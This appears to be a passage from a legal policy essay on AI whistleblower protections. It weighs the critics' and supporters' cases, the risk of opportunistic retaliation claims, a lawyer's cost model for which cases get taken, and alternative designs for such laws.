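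California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has more in common with BIPA. It awards at least $1,000 per violation and requires reminders to children at least every three hours. If a teenager used a chatbot for six hours a day over 100 days and never got a reminder, a lawyer could count 200 violations and ask for $200,000. But the teenager would have to show an injury, which BIPA doesn't require, and a court might count all the missed reminders as one violation. The legislature could settle the matter by copying Illinois's amendment to allow one minimum award per person, while still letting a child who suffered greater harm recover the full loss.

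## Would employee-driven suits serve safety or reward opportunism?

Retaliation claims are harder to abuse than the lawsuits that critics of private AI enforcement usually cite, because only a worker who made a report and was punished for it can bring one. But an AI researcher can lose millions of dollars in equity along with her job, and a claim worth that much can attract a lawyer even if it is weak.

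### What the critics oppose

The fullest case against private AI suits is *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* (Goldberg and Hansen, 2025), from the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank. It argues that only government lawyers should enforce AI rules. Goldberg and Hansen both work at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies.

They object mainly to suits by people who suffered no injury. They argue that lawyers who keep the penalties look for violations that are common and easy to prove. One person sued hotels more than 600 times in five years over disability access information on their websites, without intending to stay at any of them. Subway faced a suit because some of its "foot-long" sandwiches were half an inch short. In 2024 plaintiffs filed 2,788 suits, 67% more than the year before, under a federal law that awards up to $1,500 for each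 unwanted call or text.

Goldberg and Hansen add that it is hard to tell who is at fault when one company trains an AI model, another adapts it and a customer misuses it. A regulator can investigate before it sues and give an honest company time to fix the problem. They report that companies complied with 75% of the notices California's Attorney General sent asking them to correct a privacy violation.

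One of their comparisons is misleading because it contrasts the average payment to a single plaintiff under Illinois's biometric privacy law, $506, with $11.5 million for lawyers who may represent thousands of people. In the Facebook settlement, the lawyers received 15% of the total.

The argument for letting companies correct violations also suits privacy better than safety. A company can add a missing consent form later with little harm to anyone, but running a skipped safety test after an attack is too late to prevent it. The regulator also can't ask for a correction unless somebody tells it about the violation.

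Goldberg and Hansen accept suits by people with real injuries, though they do not discuss retaliation claims. A researcher who lost her job has an injury and knows who caused it. Their argument therefore counts against letting any member of the public sue over a breach of SB 53, but gives little reason to stop her from suing over her dismissal.

Industry groups objected to SB 53's whistleblower sections. In their letter, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they called the danger test "inherently subjective" and argued that existing laws, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and section 6310 of California's Labor Code, cover AI safety. Neither law is enough, because Sarbanes-Oxley is mainly about fraud and section 6310 covers unsafe working conditions, not an engineer's fear that a customer will misuse a model.

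The groups' objection to a special rule for one industry was stronger. California could address it by protecting all workers who report serious dangers, as New York does.

Public opponents of S. 1792, the pending federal bill, are harder to find. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a whistleblower coalition said that companies that want Congress to override state AI laws have "consistently opposed federal legislation". This general accusation from the other side doesn't show that any company lobbied against this bill.

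Employment-defence lawyers have mostly explained the new rules to their clients. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* even refers to a "growing gap" in protection. Defence lawyers worry mainly about the cost of defending a case. California's burden of proof makes it hard to end a case before trial, so a company may pay to settle a claim it would probably win.

### What the supporters want

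Supporters argue that employees see dangers first, and that a ban on retaliation places little burden on a company that doesn't retaliate. Sunny Gandhi of Encode called S. 1792 "a vital safety valve" in a statement from the Office of Senator Coons (2025). Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call whistleblower protections "light-touch, innovation-friendly". Such laws do not require a developer to run particular tests or restrict which models it releases.

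The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows how an insider can help regulators. As *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts, the company put software in 11 million vehicles that reduced their emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. Regulators noticed the discrepancy and demanded an explanation, but Volkswagen gave them technical-sounding excuses until August 2015, when an employee defied his supervisors' instructions and told them the truth. Volkswagen confessed shortly afterwards. The employee's information was so effective partly because the regulators already knew enough to understand it.

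The main academic argument for relying on insiders comes from *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026), a law review article first published in 2019. It concerns algorithms that discriminate, for example in hiring or lending. Katyal uses "private accountability" to mean companies regulating themselves, backed by whistleblowers, rather than a larger role for private plaintiffs. People often don't know that an algorithm has treated them unfairly, so they can't sue over it, but an employee who worked on the algorithm may know.

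Katyal would rely on the Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity for confidential reports. She expects the mere possibility of such a report to make companies more careful, even when it is unclear whether they have broken the law.

Her reasoning applies well to a skipped safety test, which outsiders also can't see. But since the immunity doesn't prevent dismissal, her proposal works better if the employee can also bring a retaliation claim. Goldberg and Hansen's position is compatible with such claims, since a legislature could leave penalties to the attorney general, refuse the public a right to sue, and still let fired employees sue over retaliation. SB 53 comes close to this arrangement.

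### How could an employee misuse a claim?

Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, has already filed a suit in California, as Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported in June. Kim says he repeatedly warned that releasing the Grok chatbot without proper safeguards "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts and might help people make weapons of mass destruction. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, he alleges that co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present his safety findings to the team. Neither xAI nor its parent company, SpaceX, had commented when the article appeared.

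Kim sued shortly before SpaceX listed its shares. A sceptic could see this as leverage, since a company about to sell shares wants to avoid bad publicity. But the timing of his dismissal, if he describes it correctly, suggests retaliation. The dates fit either explanation, so a court will need evidence of Ba's reasons.

#### Reporting a danger to avoid dismissal

Suppose an engineer with two poor reviews hears on Monday that layoffs are coming. On Tuesday she emails her manager a warning about a model, and on Friday she loses her job. The company can defend itself with a layoff list from the previous week. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), a case under federal discrimination law, the Supreme Court held that going ahead with a plan the employer was already considering is not evidence of retaliation.

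The engineer has a better chance if the company had no written plan. If she reported a violation of law, California's presumption of retaliation within 90 days of a report could also help her. The presumption gives some employees a reason to report when they expect to be fired. But such a report may still be true, so a regulator should check it whatever the motive.

#### Exploiting a vague test

An opportunist could exploit the vague phrase "specific and substantial" danger, but she would need more than a general fear of AI. Under a reasonable-belief test, a court asks whether someone with her knowledge could have concluded that such a danger existed. An unsupported prediction that AI will destroy humanity would probably fail this test.

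The test still leaves a company uncertain about which reports the law protects, so its safest response is not to punish anyone for a report that might qualify. This caution hurts the company when the employee really is bad at her job, but it is also how the law protects honest employees who make borderline reports.

#### Exposing secrets to competitors

Katyal points out that broad immunity might encourage employees to go on a "fishing expedition" for confidential files before they are dismissed. She cites a 2007 case in which a federal court said Sarbanes-Oxley does not authorise disgruntled employees to "pilfer a wheelbarrow" full of documents. An AI researcher could carry away a model's design on a small drive and then join a competitor.

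Legislatures can reduce this risk by protecting only the documents an employee reasonably needs for her report, and only when she gives them to officials or a lawyer. Agencies have experience keeping such material secret. Katyal notes that the Food and Drug Administration reviews confidential clinical trial data and manufacturing methods. A lawsuit is riskier than a report because court files are normally public, but a judge can seal the parts that describe the technology and leave the rest public, such as Kim's allegations about what Ba said to him, which would not help anyone copy Grok.

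#### Discouraging written records

Managers who fear lawsuits may discuss dangers by telephone or ask their staff not to put them in writing. Katyal also warns that companies may give only their most loyal employees access to their algorithms. Either would make safety worse, because a large team can't fix a problem that most of its members don't know about.

However, a company also needs records to prove that it would have fired the employee anyway, because a manager's memory of an unrecorded conversation is weak proof. Managers therefore have a reason to record an employee's poor performance even if they would rather not record her warnings. A law can correct that imbalance by requiring written safety assessments, as SB 53 does for large developers.

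### Which cases would a lawyer take?

A simple model shows how legal rules affect strong and weak claims. A lawyer who is paid only for winning will take a case if

*p × F > C*

where *p* is the chance of winning, *F* the fee for winning and *C* the lawyer's cost of running the case. The lowest chance the lawyer will accept is therefore *C/F*.

Suppose a case costs the lawyer $600,000 in staff time and experts, and the client agrees to pay 40% of any award. If the law makes a losing company pay the employee's legal fees, the lawyer can choose $1.5 million from the company instead and takes whichever sum is larger. Three researchers each lose $300,000 in salary. The first has no equity, the second also loses $3 million in equity, and the third also loses $10 million in equity. Two-thirds of the equity would have vested before the judgment, and the court counts that part as back pay. The table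 shows the lowest chance of winning at which the lawyer would take each case.

| Equity lost | Ordinary damages | With fee shifting | With doubled back pay | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never worth taking | 40% | Never worth taking | 40% |
| $3 million | 45% | 40% | 27% | 27% |
| $10 million | 15% | 15% | 9% | 9% |

For the researcher without equity, fee shifting makes a strong claim, with a 60% chance of winning, worth taking, but not a weak one, with a 20% chance. Doubling her back pay without fee shifting makes no difference, because 40% of $600,000 is much less than the case costs.

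The researcher who lost $10 million could find a lawyer for either claim under any of these rules, including ordinary damages. Because the size of her equity creates the incentive, removing fee shifting would not keep her weak claim out of court and would mainly hurt colleagues with less equity.

Doubling makes the most difference to claims in between. With both doubling and fee shifting, a lawyer would take the $3 million case at a 30% chance of winning, but would refuse it with fee shifting alone. If Congress doubled only lost salary, the lawyer would again need a 40% chance to take that case. But companies would then risk less by taking away equity, which is often their strongest means of pressure.

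A lawyer deciding whether to take a case considers the chance of winning, and a true claim can still be hard to prove. An honest employee may have only a 20% chance if her manager ordered her firing in a phone call that left no written record.

#### What early dismissal changes

Suppose a judge reviews each case after the lawyer has spent $100,000 and dismisses those that look hopeless. If *q* is the chance of surviving this review and *p* is now the chance of winning after that, the lawyer takes the case when

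*q × p × F > $100,000 + q × $500,000*

With a fee of $1.5 million, a claim that has an 80% chance of surviving the review is worth taking if it has at least a 42% chance of winning at trial, barely more than the original 40%. That threshold rises to 67% for a claim with a 20% chance of surviving, so lawyers will refuse most weak claims.

But some honest employees can't get the evidence they need until the company has to hand over its documents. If such a claim has a 30% chance of surviving the review, a lawyer would take it only with at least a 56% chance of winning at trial, so would turn it down even if the documents would give the employee a 50% chance. A judge could reduce this problem by ordering the company to produce a few important documents, such as messages about the dismissal, before the review.

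In the $10 million case, if a weak claim has a 20% chance of surviving early review, the lawyer needs a 24% chance of winning at trial with fee shifting alone, but only 14% if the law also doubles back pay. Doubling back pay can therefore undo the review's effect for the employees with the most equity.

The model leaves out quick settlements, which are the easiest way to profit from a weak claim. A company that expects to spend $1.5 million on its defence might pay $200,000 to end a hopeless case, and the lawyer's share would be $80,000. If a threatening letter and a short complaint cost $10,000 to write, the lawyer would profit on average even if only one company in five paid. Early review makes this tactic less profitable, because a company that can win for $150,000 has no financial reason to pay $200,000, though it might still pay to avoid publicity.

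### The warnings that nobody makes

A legislature should consider the valid warnings that employees never make, as well as the weak claims that critics point to. An employee with $3 million of unvested equity who sees a 20% chance of losing her job if she gives a warning faces an expected equity loss of $600,000. If she could sue and had a 50% chance of recovering everything, the expected loss would fall to $300,000. That might persuade some employees to speak, but $300,000 is still a lot to risk for a danger they are unsure about.

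Companies can also silence people without firing them. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, which found that sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know that. Luskin notes that the whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI in 2024 said its agreements required employees to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities. Employees at private companies often depend on company-organised share sales to turn their equity into cash. A company can also cut off an outside tester's access to its models.

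An agency can deal with some of this without private lawsuits. The SEC prohibits agreements that impede tips, and a single penalty under that rule reached $18 million in fiscal year 2024, according to Sayidali and colleagues. A similar rule for AI would not give employees a way to bring weak claims.

Suppose a retaliation law led to 20 extra weak claims a year, each costing a company $2 million in legal fees and settlements, for a total of $40 million. The law would be worth that cost if the extra warnings reduced the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.4 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change, which is one reason both sides rely so heavily on examples from other industries. The warnings would also reduce the risk only if someone acted on the valid ones. If false alarms took up all of an agency's time, more reports could make a disaster more likely.

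### Which design would work best?

Lawmakers can choose among several ways to discourage weak claims or encourage valid reports.

| Design | What it achieves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Agency screening first | An investigator can settle or reject a claim cheaply | Months may pass while the employee has no job and the company releases the model |
| Reasonable-belief test | It protects careful employees who turn out to be wrong | Sincere warnings based on poor evidence |
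| Fee liability for bad-faith claims | It makes invented claims riskier | Some honest claims by people who fear that a judge will misjudge them |
| Confidential filing | It keeps secrets from competitors and makes publicity less useful as a threat | The public learns about the danger later, or never |
| Cash rewards | They attract reports from people who would otherwise stay silent | Staff time spent on false tips, and perhaps some moral motivation |
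| A regulator able to judge the report | It can act on valid warnings and reject false ones quickly | Public money, and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire |

Supporters of whistleblower protection have already accepted agency screening. The Center for AI Policy's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* proposes the same route as S. 1792, which starts with a complaint to the Labor Department. But the screening is weak, because an employee can appeal an investigator's rejection within the department and then sue if there is no final decision after 180 days. If Congress made the investigator's rejection final, more weak claims would be stopped, but probably many good ones would be too, since many Sarbanes-Oxley claims failed at this stage for technical reasons.

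The strictness of the belief test should depend on who may receive the disclosure. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes the looser test, which requires a reasonable belief that disclosure makes a catastrophe less likely. That test carries a modest risk of abuse if the employee may tell only officials. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would also protect public disclosure if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. Combining the two proposals would let an employee publish confidential information on the basis of a small risk. A legislature that protects public disclosure should therefore keep a stricter test for it.

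An employee who loses should have to pay the company's legal fees only if the claim was baseless or brought in bad faith. If every losing employee had to pay, a researcher with a 60% chance of winning $310,000 would also face a 40% chance of owing the company's $1.5 million legal bill. Her expected loss of $600,000 would exceed her expected gain of $186,000, so she would have to drop a strong claim.

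Confidential filing could follow the model of qui tam suits, which begin under seal while the government investigates. An employee could file her retaliation claim under seal and send a copy to the attorney general. After 60 days, a judge would publish everything except trade secrets and dangerous technical details. Without this limit, a company could use the secrecy to hide the retaliation itself.

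The case for cash rewards depends on what the employee has seen. Katyal describes a survey by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel that asked roughly 2,000 employees how they would respond if their employer were defrauding the government. The results suggested that rewards matter more when misconduct seems minor, and can be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people find it morally offensive. A researcher who fears a mass-casualty attack may need protection more than payment, while a reward could help expose a missing safety report. But the survey measured what people predicted they would do, with no real job at stake.

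A capable regulator would improve all of these designs, but it needs to be able to test AI models as well as read documents. Katyal explains that reading an algorithm's code often reveals little about its effects, so investigators have to run it on data. To check a warning about biological weapons, officials would need access to the model, people who understand both AI and biology, and a secure place to test it. This would be expensive, but it would also help falsely accused companies, because the regulator could clear them without waiting years for a court to decide why an employee lost her job.
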